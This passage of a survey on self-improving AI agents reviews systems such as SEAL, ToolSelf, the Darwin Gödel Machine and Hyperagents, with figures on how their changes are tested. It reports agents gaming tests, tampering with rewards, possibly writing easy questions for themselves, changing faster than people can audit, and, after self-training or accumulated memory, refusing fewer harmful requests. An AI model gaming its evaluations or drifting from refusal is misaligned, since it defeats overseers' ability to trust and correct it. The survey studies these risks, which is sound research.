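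A second experiment let the model choose training settings. It used ARC, a set of grid puzzles in which a few worked examples illustrate a hidden rule, and a small Llama model with one billion weights. Each self-edit specified which variations of the examples to generate (rotations, reflections, changes of size), how large each correction to the weights should be, how many times to go through the data, and which parts of the text to learn from. Without any update, the model solved none of the puzzles. Before SEAL training, 20 percent of self-edits led to a correct solution, and after it, 72.5 percent did.

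The test set had eight puzzles with five self-edits each, so the percentages stand for 29 and 8 successes out of 40. A hand-tuned configuration solved all eight puzzles, although the researchers had selected puzzles that this kind of training could solve. A small model can evidently learn to configure its own training, but in this case it had not learned to do so as well as people could.

SEAL also forgets earlier material. When Zweiger and colleagues updated one model on a stream of passages, its scores on earlier passages gradually declined, though they never collapsed completely. This isn't surprising, because the reward depends only on the current passage. The model therefore learns to write the notes that best help it with that passage, even if the update damages what it learned before. Zweiger and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for this loss.

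Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because the system has to train and question a whole model. At 250 self-edits per round, that comes to two or three hours if the tests run one after another. A bigger obstacle is that every passage needs questions with known answers. Zweiger and colleagues propose having the model write its own questions while it can still see the passage. This would allow training on the enormous amount of text that comes without questions. It would also give the model control over its own evaluation, and the model might then earn more reward by asking easier questions than by writing better notes.

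### Templates written by the model

SEAL's model fills in a template that people wrote, such as an instruction to list the implications of a passage. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) had the model write the template before filling it in. This template specifies the form of the training data and the main training settings. The training algorithm stays fixed.

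The experiments used Qwen3-8B and the same 50 training passages. In each round, the model wrote five templates and filled in each one three times per passage, producing 750 self-edits to train on and test. One version of the system discarded its templates after every round, so it carried forward only the change to its weights. Another kept an archive of all the templates with their scores, and showed the model the two best and the two worst before it wrote new ones.

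Two templates written by people served as the comparison. "Implications" asks for a list of implications, and "Rewrite" asks the model to rewrite the passage in several different ways. The version without an archive did about as well as "Implications". The version with an archive did better than that, but peaked at 45.1 percent correct, against 50.3 for "Rewrite". (These scores are not comparable with SEAL's own, because the model is different and the training data left out the original passage.)

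Cheong and colleagues seeded the archive with the two best and the two worst of SEAL's human-written templates, so the model had good examples from the first round, but it still fell short of the best human design. The templates also quickly became alike in both versions. The archive made performance somewhat more robust in the short run, but it could also speed up this loss of variety, probably because a model shown two winning templates tends to write something similar. Cheong and colleagues think a system like this may need an explicit push towards novelty before it can consistently beat a carefully tuned human design.

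The experiment tested one fairly small model on a single kind of task, so its result doesn't establish a limit on what models can do. The researchers chose Qwen3-8B because earlier Qwen models, and those without a reasoning mode, often failed to produce usable data and settings. If the ability of models to design their own training appears somewhere between those models and Qwen3-8B, stronger models may well do it better.

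### Changing the set-up during a task

An agent can also adjust how it works before it has learned anything lasting. Most agents keep the same instructions and tools from the start of a job to the end. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TOOLSELF*, give the agent a tool that replaces its own configuration. At stage i of a task the configuration is

Cᵢ = (qᵢ, σᵢ, Tᵢ, Kᵢ, mᵢ)

where q is the current sub-goal, σ the strategy, T the set of tools, K the knowledge carried over from earlier stages, and m the rule for what to keep, shorten or drop from the context.

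Suppose the billing agent from earlier discovers that the build process overwrites its edits. Its first sub-goal, to edit the generated file, no longer makes sense. The agent calls the reconfiguration tool with a summary of what happened, a new sub-goal (edit the schema and run the generator) and its reasons for the change. The tool stores the summary and returns the original task, the earlier summaries and a list of all available tools. The model then writes the next configuration, which might drop web search, add the generator and record where the schema is. The new stage begins with an empty history, so the agent continues with only what it chose to put into K.

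The full list of tools appears only at these moments. During a stage the agent sees only the few it selected, which reduces the number of mistaken calls. The same model that does the work also decides whether to change course. Many other systems leave that decision to a separate planner, which receives only reports of the work, and these may omit something important.

Without special training, ToolSelf did about as well as agents built for particular kinds of task. The researchers then trained it, first to imitate a teacher model's successful runs, and then with a single success-or-failure signal for each whole run, since the benefit of a good reconfiguration may appear only much later. The trained agent scored an average of 28.8 points higher than a fixed-configuration baseline across benchmarks for research, general assistance and programming.

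ToolSelf has a great deal of freedom within a task, but it does not update itself, because each task starts with a new configuration and the weights do not change while it works. In training, people chose the tasks, the algorithm and the measure of success. If the control program were extended slightly to save configurations that had worked well and load them for similar tasks, the agent's choices would start to accumulate in its scaffold, and it would then be updating itself.

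### Choosing by competence

To choose a sensible strategy, an agent needs an accurate estimate of its own abilities. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) describes several systems that try to provide one. MUSE learns to assess its own competence and uses the estimate to select a strategy for unfamiliar tasks. SMART learns when the knowledge in its weights is enough and when it should use a tool. MetaCogAgent decides which specialist agent should take a task by combining a record of past performance with an assessment of the task. Yang's paper proposes a design without implementing it, so it adds no test results for any of these systems.

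An agent that overestimates its own accuracy may skip searches that would help it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each search deducts 0.05. The agent puts its chance of being right at 0.95 from memory and 0.97 after a search. It expects 0.95 points from answering from memory and 0.97 − 0.05 = 0.92 from searching, so it skips the search. If its real chance from memory is only 0.70, it loses 0.22 points on average, and it will repeat the mistake on similar questions until something corrects the estimate. An overconfident agent that plans its own practice has a worse problem, because it will not practise what it wrongly believes it can do.

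The evidence on whether language models know their own abilities is mixed. Liu and van der Schaar cite work in which models sorted mathematics problems by the skills they require and identified training tasks that would help them. They also cite work in which models could not reliably tell whether they were able to do a task, or were confused about whether they had access to live tools. (People misjudge their own learning as well.)

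Yang's design keeps the model's opinion of itself out of the record of its competence. Services outside the agent's control record estimates based on benchmarks and the outcomes of past tasks, which the model may interpret but cannot alter. This is a good safeguard against flattering self-reports, but past results are least informative about unfamiliar tasks, where an agent most needs to know its limits.

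### Who decides what

The table sorts the systems by the six learning decisions. "Fixed rule" means that a procedure written by people decides each case automatically.

| System | Objective | Practice tasks | Learning method | Evaluator | Acceptance of a change | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | People | Agent | People | Agent | Fixed rule | People |
| Absolute Zero | People | Agent, within three types of exercise | People | Fixed rule (Python checks the answer) | Fixed rule | People |
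| SEAL | People | People | Shared: the agent writes the training data and, for puzzles, picks the settings | People | Fixed rule | People |
| SEAL with templates written by the model | People | People | Shared: the agent also designs the template | People, with another model as judge | Fixed rule | People |
| ToolSelf, within one task | Shared: people set the task, the agent sets sub-goals | None | Agent, but nothing lasts | Agent | Agent | Agent |

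MUSE, SMART and MetaCogAgent have no row in the table because the choices Yang describes concern how to do a task or who should do it. These choices may influence what an agent learns, but they are not decisions about learning.

In the four systems that make lasting changes, neither the agent nor a person reviews individual updates before they are accepted. Voyager stores every program that passes the check, and the other three train on whatever earned a reward. People wrote these rules, so the systems count as extrinsic on this decision even though no one looks at each change. A rule that accepts 750 results in an afternoon is a safeguard only to the extent that the people who wrote it foresaw what could go wrong.

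There is already a case for letting agents choose their own practice tasks, since Voyager's choices beat a list written by people and Absolute Zero used no such list. The case for letting them choose how to learn is weaker, because the best human designs still did better in both the puzzle experiment and the search for templates. Those results come from models with one to eight billion weights, so developers of much larger models may already see different results.

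Liu and van der Schaar wrote in 2025 that "Few, if any, systems attempt to adapt or revise how learning occurs". Voyager, one of their examples, picks its tasks but goes through the same loop for all of them. SEAL, which appeared the same year, is a possible counterexample, because after two rounds its model turns a passage into different training data than it did at the start. However, the outer training loop makes that change, and the model never compares two ways of learning and decides to switch.

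The template experiment comes closer. The model proposes different ways of learning and writes new ones based on how earlier ones scored. But it still uses one training algorithm on one type of task, so it cannot determine that a note would work better than a weight update, or detect when a method has stopped working. Liu and van der Schaar had in mind this kind of adjustment to changing conditions.

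Under Yang's stricter test, self-improvement is recursive only when accepted changes alter the process that produces later improvements. This rules out an agent that repeats a fixed reflection prompt. In the notation used earlier, the agent has to change U, the update operator, as well as θ or Σ. By Yang's account, a 2026 system called MetaSkill-Evolve does this with two loops. A fast loop improves the agent's skills for its tasks, and a slower one changes how the agent improves those skills.

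If that description is accurate, "few" still seems about right, but "if any" is out of date. Having a second loop doesn't show who wrote the procedure that runs it. An agent can take over that procedure only if it has permission to edit the code that contains it. Hyperagents, another system from 2026, has this permission and can modify the process by which it modifies itself.

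## Agents that rewrite their own code, and how changes are tested

An agent that edits its own code can break it, so it needs a rule for deciding which edits to keep. The strictest rule is in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), which describes a hypothetical machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

The Gödel machine starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the outside world in some ordinary way, and the other searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms, statements that the machine takes for granted, which describe its hardware, its rewards and costs, its environment and its own initial program. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now leads to higher utility than leaving the code alone. A typical utility function is

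u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

which is the expected sum of the rewards r from the current time step t to the end of the machine's life at T. Once the searcher has such a proof, the machine runs the new program, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching, so the proof must show that switching now is better than waiting for a rewrite the searcher might find later. This is why Schmidhuber calls an accepted rewrite globally optimal, given the machine's resources and its initial search method. A program that takes every small gain has no such guarantee, because a gain now can block a bigger one later.

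Because the machine adopts only changes it can prove beneficial, it must ignore many good ones. The logician Kurt Gödel, after whom it is named, showed that any sound formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Even with unlimited computing power, the machine would have to pass over improvements whose benefit it cannot prove, and a real machine would also miss those it cannot prove in time. Schmidhuber replies that humans cannot do much about an unprovable improvement either. This is fair as a point about proofs, but engineers routinely adopt changes on weaker evidence.

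EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, relied on a person instead. It stored its rules of thumb as code that it could modify and test. According to Ren and colleagues, its practical success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and discarded unproductive rules. They take this criticism from their co-author Schmidhuber, who had a competing approach. In terms of the six learning decisions, EURISKO proposed changes while its user evaluated them and largely controlled acceptance, and such a system can improve only as fast as someone can read its output.

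Current systems mostly use tests. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) argues that it is impossible in practice to prove whether a change to an AI system will help without making restrictive assumptions about the system. For example, a new tool for running tests ought to help a programmer, but its effect on an agent depends on the task and how the model was trained, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. It is much easier to run the changed agent on some tasks and count how many it solves. Unlike a proof, the count is evidence only about tasks like the ones in the test.

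### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues started with a deliberately simple coding agent. It had a frozen model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its 2024 version, and two tools: a command line and an editor that could only view or overwrite whole files. Every working version of the agent goes into an archive. The system ran for 80 rounds, each of which produced one new agent:

1. A selection program picks a parent from the archive.
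2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, to check that it can still edit code, and then 50 more. If it solves over 40 percent and ranks among the top two, it attempts another 140.
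5. The archive keeps the child if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The selection program gives each agent a weight w, and the chance of selection is proportional to it:

w = s × h, with s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) and h = 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solves, and n is the number of working children it has. An agent with no working children gets a weight of 0.5 if it solves half the tasks and 0.047 if it solves 20 percent, so the better agent is about ten times as likely to become a parent. Once the better agent has ten working children, its weight drops to 0.045, and the two are about equally likely to be chosen. Any agent short of a perfect score can still become a parent.

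The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The table shows the percentage of the tasks used in the search that each version's best agent solved.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
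| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, always edits the latest working version | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The archive matters because it lets the full system go back to an older version after a bad edit, which would otherwise handicap all later ones. It also lets the system continue from a version that looks worse for a while. In the line that led to the best agent on SWE-bench, scores twice fell below the parent's, after rounds 4 and 56.

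When the starting agent made every edit, the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, so plain editing and testing account for well over half of the gain. Letting improved agents do the editing, which is self-improvement in the strict sense, added another 11 points. On Polyglot it added 10 points, which is probably not due to chance, since three runs of the full system on that benchmark averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of only 2.3.

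Most of the changes were ordinary engineering. They let the agents view files by line, replace single passages, make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best, and take earlier attempts into account. Some of the benefit carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0 percent of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well, scoring only about one point higher than the starting agent with either of two Claude models.

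One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing a single agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. Roughly half of the 80 child agents worked, so the basic tests alone would have cost about $14,000. Most of the money was therefore probably spent on finding out which changes to keep.

The agent edits its own code but has limited functional autonomy over its learning. Following a prompt that people wrote, o1 selects each change, and the agent determines how to implement it. People also chose the benchmark, the acceptance rule and the number of rounds.

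### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin system assumes that an agent that solves more coding tasks is also better at improving itself, because both involve writing code. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a 2025 paper, finds that the two often come apart. Its measure of an agent's potential combines the benchmark scores of the agent's descendants. (Biologists call an ancestor and all its descendants a clade, a term the paper takes from Julian Huxley.)

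Suppose agent A solves 50 percent of the tasks and its descendants solve 44, 45 and 46 percent. Agent B solves 42 percent, but its descendants solve 48, 51 and 54 percent. The Darwin system selects parents based only on an agent's own score and its number of children, so it favors A. B is the better parent if agents are judged by their descendants' average score, which is 51 percent for B and 45 percent for A.

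The paper also connects this measure to the original Gödel machine through a theorem. According to the summary in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a system that knew the measure's true value for every agent could simulate the Gödel machine, under certain assumptions. A real system can only estimate this value from descendants it has already produced and tested, and a new agent has no descendants. The theorem justifies the choice of measure, but it doesn't restore the guarantee that the Gödel machine gets from proving that a change is beneficial.

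Reported scores have risen quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 56.7 percent for the Huxley system on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and 78.3 percent for a later system on a set of the same name. The later system uses a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the higher score may be due more to the model than to the method of self-improvement.

### Hyperagents

Outside programming, the assumption behind the Darwin system looks even weaker. An agent that gets better at writing poetry does not thereby get better at editing its code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, therefore made the improvement procedure itself editable. (Jenny Zhang is the first author of both papers.)

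A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent does the job, and the meta agent modifies the program, including its own code. This avoids stacking improvers on top of each other, which would always leave the top one fixed. The meta agent starts with a command line and a file editor. It receives the locations of the code and past test results, the number of rounds remaining, and an instruction to modify any part of the code. The archive works as before.

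The experiments covered four kinds of task:

- Coding, on Polyglot.
- Paper review, in which the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it.
- Robot reward design, in which the agent writes the reward for training a simulated four-legged robot. It practised on rewards for walking, and the test asked for a reward that gets the robot's torso as high as possible, which works best if the robot jumps.
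- Grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, which the researchers kept back for testing transfer.

On coding, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin system, although nothing in their design was specific to programming. For paper review and robot rewards, the researchers ran each method five times. The table shows the median score on test tasks that the agents never saw during the search.

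| Method | Paper review (percent correct) | Robot reward (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin system, designed for coding | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin system, adapted by people to each task | 59.0 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the first meta agent throughout | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 71.0 | 0.372 |
| Existing solution written by people | 63.0 | 0.348 |

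The starting scores of zero on paper review exaggerate the progress. The starting agent failed because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the improvement came from learning the correct format. Guessing is a better baseline, and it probably gets about half the papers right, since one version in the middle of a run accepted 94 percent of them and was right 52 percent of the time. Compared with that, 71 percent is a respectable but much smaller gain.

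Hyperagents were significantly better than the original Darwin system and than both versions with a part removed. Their lead over the Darwin system that people had adapted to each task was not statistically significant, but five runs are too few to reliably detect a moderate difference. The safest reading is that hyperagents can replace the human work of adapting the system to a new field, though the evidence that they do it better than people is weak.

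Zhang and colleagues tested whether the meta agent had become better at improving things in general by moving agents from the paper and robot tasks to mathematics grading. They froze the meta agent, let it produce new task agents for 50 rounds, and measured how much the best one improved on the starting score. The gain was 0.630 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0 for an untrained meta agent. Moving only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.620, while moving only the task agent gave 0.100, so evidently the improvement procedure was what carried over. Meta agents from the adapted Darwin system produced no gain on the new task.

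The evolved meta agents had built a program to track scores across versions and a memory to store their conclusions. In one note, they recorded that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, and that version 64 was better balanced, and they proposed combining the two. In a later note, they blamed a drop in accuracy on an overcorrection.

This is the clearest case so far of an agent changing its own learning strategy, but the advantage may be mostly a faster start. When every part could keep evolving for 200 rounds, the transferred agents reached 0.640 and agents that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was again not significant. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

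For safety, the agents' code ran in isolated containers with limited time, memory and computing power and no general access to the outside network. The researchers logged every prompt, tool call, code change and test result, and published the logs. In the main experiments, the agents could not change the tests or the rule for selecting parents. Preliminary experiments let them change the selection rule, which Zhang and colleagues consider a promising direction. They warn that such systems could begin to change faster than people can audit them.

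### Errors in acceptance

All these systems depend on it being easier to check a change than to produce a good one. This difference is called the generation-verification gap. The gap is wide for a sudoku puzzle, which takes work to solve but only a minute to check. It is narrower for a research idea, because judging whether the idea is good can be as hard as having it. A system can improve by filtering its own output only where it can tell good output from bad better than chance.

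Suppose a share q of the proposed changes are real improvements. The evaluator accepts a good change with probability a and a bad one with probability b. Among the accepted changes, the share of good ones is

qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

An evaluator that accepts good and bad changes at the same rate contributes nothing, because the share of good changes is the same after testing as before. Suppose instead that it accepts 90 percent of good changes and 30 percent of bad ones. If 40 percent of the proposed changes are good, two thirds of the accepted ones are good. If only 10 percent are good, that share drops to a quarter, and the rest are useless or harmful. As real improvements get rarer, which is likely to happen once a system has found the easy ones, a smaller share of the changes the evaluator accepts will be good.

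An agent that judges itself tends to make this worse. A model that misunderstands a task when it writes a solution will often misunderstand it in the same way when it checks the solution, so b is close to a for those mistakes. A separate call to the model with a fresh context can catch slips, but it doesn't remove a shared misconception. Running the code can expose one, because the program either produces the required output or it doesn't. SEAL had questions with known answers, and the paper reviewers could be compared with actual conference decisions.

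The problem is older than language models. Ren and colleagues conclude from EURISKO's dependence on its user that self-improvement needs sound evaluation, and they believe that modern agents still face this difficulty. They also cite 2011 theoretical work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who argued that self-modifying agents risk deceiving themselves or tampering with their own rewards.

Even an outside test can reward the wrong thing. In some experiments, agents have raised their scores by exploiting a weakness in the test rather than getting better at the task. A test can also be incomplete. If a coding benchmark doesn't measure security, an edit that speeds up the work by skipping security checks looks like an improvement, and that version's descendants inherit it. Zhang and colleagues warn that the loop could amplify such a fault over successive generations.

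Information about the tests may have leaked into the changes made to the Darwin system, because the o1 model that proposed them could read the benchmark's private tests for the failed task. The coding agent could not see those tests during evaluation. The researchers told o1 to propose general improvements, and they found no sign of memorised solutions when they inspected the logs and code changes. Still, scores on those tasks are weaker evidence than scores on tasks that no part of the system had seen.

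### Luck in the winning score

Scores can rise even if nobody cheats and no agent improves. Imagine 80 variants of an agent that are all equally good, each with a 50 percent chance of solving any task. A program tests each variant independently on 60 tasks. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is

SE = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065

or about 6.5 points. Most variants will score between 43 and 57 percent. But the system reports the best one, and the highest of 80 such results lies on average about 2.4 standard errors above the true value. The winner therefore appears to solve about 66 percent of the tasks. Those 16 extra points are luck.

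Testing the winner on new tasks brings its expected score back to 50 percent, because luck on the old tasks does not carry over. The new score still has a standard error of 6.5 points with 60 tasks or 3.2 with 240, but it is not biased upwards. The new test does not change the choice of winner.

Choosing the top scorer still makes sense when the variants differ in ability. If their true abilities vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner will score almost 20 points above average, and about 7 of those points will reflect a real difference in ability. Someone who tests only once would get a better agent but would overestimate the improvement by a factor of more than two.

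The Darwin system also had 80 rounds and 60 basic tasks, but the calculation doesn't transfer exactly. Only about 41 of its variants worked, which lowers the lead expected from luck to about 14 points. All of them also faced the same tasks, and luck can't create differences on a task that every variant solves or that none does. If half of the tasks were like this, the lead among 80 variants would be about 11 points instead of 16.

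Luck alone cannot explain a rise from 20 to 50 percent, because the best of eighty copies of the starting agent would probably have scored only about 33 percent. The further test on SWE-bench reduced the effect of luck, but its 200 tasks included the original 60. If luck had raised an agent's score on those 60 tasks by 16 points, its score on all 200 would still be almost 5 points too high.

On the Polyglot benchmark, the Darwin system's best agent solved 38.0 percent of the 50 tasks used in the search, but only 30.7 percent of the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both, 14.0 and 14.2 percent, so the search tasks were not especially easy for it. The best agent's gain over the starting agent was therefore 24 points on the search tasks and 16.5 on the full benchmark. The difference may be due to luck, or the agent may have adapted to the search tasks. Testing on the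 full benchmark corrects for most of either effect.

A new test set gives an unbiased score only if nobody has used it to choose between versions of an agent. If engineers try ten finalists on it and keep the best, they are again favoring versions that got lucky on the test. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes AIDE², a system that keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. This stops the agent from studying the questions, but each decision to keep or reject a rewrite still reveals a little about them, so over hundreds of rounds the search can adapt to the hidden set as well.

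New tasks do not help if they share a flaw with the old ones. An agent that has learned to exploit a scoring program will also exploit it on new tasks. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues concede that withholding test tasks from the agents prevents direct leaks, but that agents could still game the scores that guide the search. To detect such gaming, people need a different kind of test or have to read what the agent did.

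### Limits on what a scaffold can learn

Better tests do not remove every obstacle. In *Harness Evolution as Learning*, Gan, Gong and Liu (2026) studied how much an agent can improve by changing its scaffold while its weights stay frozen. Their agent, a personal assistant built on Claude Haiku 4.5, learns a user's preferences in simulated apps for messages, payments and music. They measured how often it violates a preference that applies.

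They write R(c) for the expected loss of an agent with scaffold c, and R* for the loss of an ideal assistant. The shortfall splits into three parts:

R(c) − R* = [R(c₁) − R*] + [R(c₂) − R(c₁)] + [R(c) − R(c₂)]

Here c₁ is the best scaffold of the permitted kind, c₂ is the one that best fits the feedback so far, and c is the one the agent has arrived at. The agent can therefore fall short because no permitted scaffold can express the right behaviour, because there is too little feedback, or because its updates have not found the scaffold that best fits that feedback.

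Text notes are enough for some user preferences, but not for those that need calculation or a record of the past. When the context included an instruction to sign text messages with the user's first name, violations fell from 100 percent to zero. Even with a clear instruction, though, the assistant got a character count wrong in 50 percent of cases and a running total of payments wrong in 44 percent. Code that did the calculation lowered these rates to 17 percent and zero, respectively.

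Gan and colleagues explain this with a theorem, which assumes that context only changes how much weight a frozen model gives to behaviours it already has. Notes can then produce any mixture of those behaviours but nothing else. If every mixture does worse than the ideal behaviour by some minimum amount, rewriting the notes will never close that gap. Code can compute a value or change an action before it takes effect, so an agent allowed to write its own control code can escape this limit.

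More notes are not always better either. With no notes, the assistant violated 77 percent of the applicable preferences. With 10 notes it violated 20 percent, but with 20 to 150 notes the rate went back up to between 25 and 27 percent, although every note concerned a relevant preference. For a simplified case, Gan and colleagues derive an upper bound on the expected shortfall. Suppose there are d yes-or-no preferences, L notes and n pieces of feedback, and each piece is correct with probability ½ + γ. The bound is then

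max(d − L, 0)/d + L · exp(−2γ²⌊n/L⌋)

The first term is the share of preferences without a note, and the second covers notes that are wrong because too little feedback supports them. (The brackets around n/L mean rounding down.) With 8 preferences and 200 pieces of feedback that are right 80 percent of the time, the bound is 0.50 for 4 notes, because half of the preferences have no note. It falls to 0.09 with 8 notes and rises to 0.27 with 10, because each note is then based on 20 pieces of feedback instead of 25.

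A rising upper bound weakens the guarantee, but the agent may not perform any worse. The experiment also differs from the theory because its longer lists reused notes from a fixed pool, so they did not simply spread the same feedback over more and more new notes. The assistant may have done worse because it overlooks or misapplies instructions in a long context. There is reason to prune the notes whether the problem is thinly spread feedback or a long context.

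The remaining limit is in the updates themselves. Gan and colleagues gave four published self-improvement methods 24 practice interactions with a user who had five preferences. The violation rate was 88 percent without memory and 7 percent with a correct description of all five preferences. The two best methods ended near 48 percent, having made most of their progress in the first six interactions before levelling off.

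The feedback was part of the problem, because for two of the preferences it identified the faulty field without giving the correct format. But it was not the only problem, since a variant that received full corrections and rewrote its entire memory each time still ended at about 78 percent. The agent may also record preferences the user never expressed. In an illustration in the paper, it responds to a complaint about a missing signature by recording that the user wants a full name and a politer tone.

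If updates are biased in this way, repeating them may not help. Gan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the average loss from poor updates eventually stays at or above

μβ² / (2(1 + ρ)²)

β measures how far a single update pushes the agent away from the scaffold that best fits the evidence. The number ρ, which is below 1, measures how strongly the updates pull different scaffolds towards each other, and μ measures how steeply errors increase away from the best fit. Halving the bias cuts this minimum to a quarter, but more rounds leave it unchanged.

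The theorem applies to an agent that keeps updating one current scaffold by the same rule. The Darwin system can return to any version in its archive, so the proof does not directly cover it. A biased test could still steer its search in the wrong direction. Gan and colleagues recommend more informative feedback and independent validation of memory edits, both of which address the bias.

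## How behaviour changes as self-updates accumulate

A high score on programming tasks does not show whether an agent would still refuse to write a virus. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, checked this kind of behaviour in several self-improving agents. They define misevolution as self-improvement that takes an unintended direction and leads to undesirable or harmful behaviour. It can happen without an attacker, even when every task the agent practises on is harmless.

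They looked at updates to four parts of an agent: its weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow. (The workflow is the part of the control code that determines which calls to the model the agent makes and how it combines the outputs.)

### Self-training

To study changes to the weights, they mainly used Absolute Zero, in which a model writes programming exercises and trains on its own attempts to solve them. They tested the published models from before and after self-training on harmful requests from four collections: HarmBench (400 requests), HEx-PHI (300), SALAD-Bench (about 21,000) and RedCode-Gen (160 requests for malicious code). The table gives the percentage of safe answers before and after self-training, except for RedCode-Gen, where it gives the percentage of refusals.

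| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Base | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All fourteen scores fell after self-training. A few drops are small enough to be due to chance (a 4.5-point drop on HarmBench is 18 answers), but SALAD-Bench has so many requests that chance can't explain a drop of six points or more. The largest change was on malicious code, where the smaller coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests before self-training and one afterwards.

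These models provide little evidence about commercial products because a base model has not had the later training that teaches a model to refuse. The two base models already gave unsafe answers to about a third of the HarmBench requests at the start, so they had little refusal behaviour to lose. Shao and colleagues did see a decline in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had been trained to refuse, after a method called AgentGen trained it on planning tasks in environments that a language model generated.

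SEAgent, which operates a computer through the screen, has a component that sets it harder tasks as it improves. After self-training, it completed something unsafe in 55.3 percent of 140 risky tasks from the RiOSWorld benchmark, up from 39.5 percent. Part of this rise may be due to competence, since a more skilful agent will complete more tasks of every kind, including harmful ones. But the agent also set out to do unsafe things more often. Before self-training it refused to put a horrifying picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, but afterwards it opened an image editor and started. It also stopped avoiding phishing websites, and its rate of unsafe completions there rose from 18 to 71 percent. On robot checks the rate fell from 44 to 13 percent. These category figures are rough because each category has only around a dozen tasks.

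Shao and colleagues inspected the exercises Absolute Zero had generated for itself and found nothing harmful in them. They then trained the original 7B coding model to imitate the correct solutions from the self-training run, without reinforcement learning. Its HarmBench score fell from 70.5 to 52.25 percent, compared with 63.5 percent for the reinforcement learning version. They suspect that the pressure to optimise is a main cause. The comparison shows that training on harmless, correct programs can make a model less safe, but it doesn't isolate the effect of that pressure, because the two methods differ in several ways.

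### Memory

Accumulated memory can make an agent refuse fewer harmful requests even when its weights do not change. SE-Agent is a coding agent that distils strategies from its past attempts into a memory, which it loads before new tasks. Shao and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, then gave it the 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 99.4 percent of them without the memory and 54.4 percent with it.

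The rate of successful attacks rose less, from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent did not refuse, but it also did not produce code that counted as a success.

The prompt changed along with the memory. The original prompt was one sentence describing the model as a helpful coding assistant. The later prompt added an invitation to learn from previous successful tasks and use their strategies. Some of the drop could therefore come from this invitation or from a longer context, rather than from what the agent had learned.

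*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing control for context length. Agents collected memories from harmless tasks only, then faced harmful ones with up to three relevant memories in the context. In the control condition, extra general instructions of the same length replaced the memories. The table shows how often agents acted unsafely on BrowserART, a set of harmful tasks for agents that use a web browser.

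| Model | No memories (%) | Memories (%) | Longer instructions instead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length made almost no difference, so the content of the memories must be responsible for most of the increase. With a fixed set of memories, all seven models showed an increase on all three benchmarks. This is good support for the direction of the earlier result, with newer models and a better design. However, the increases of 5 to 16 points are much smaller than the 45-point fall in SE-Agent's refusals, although the two tests measure different things.

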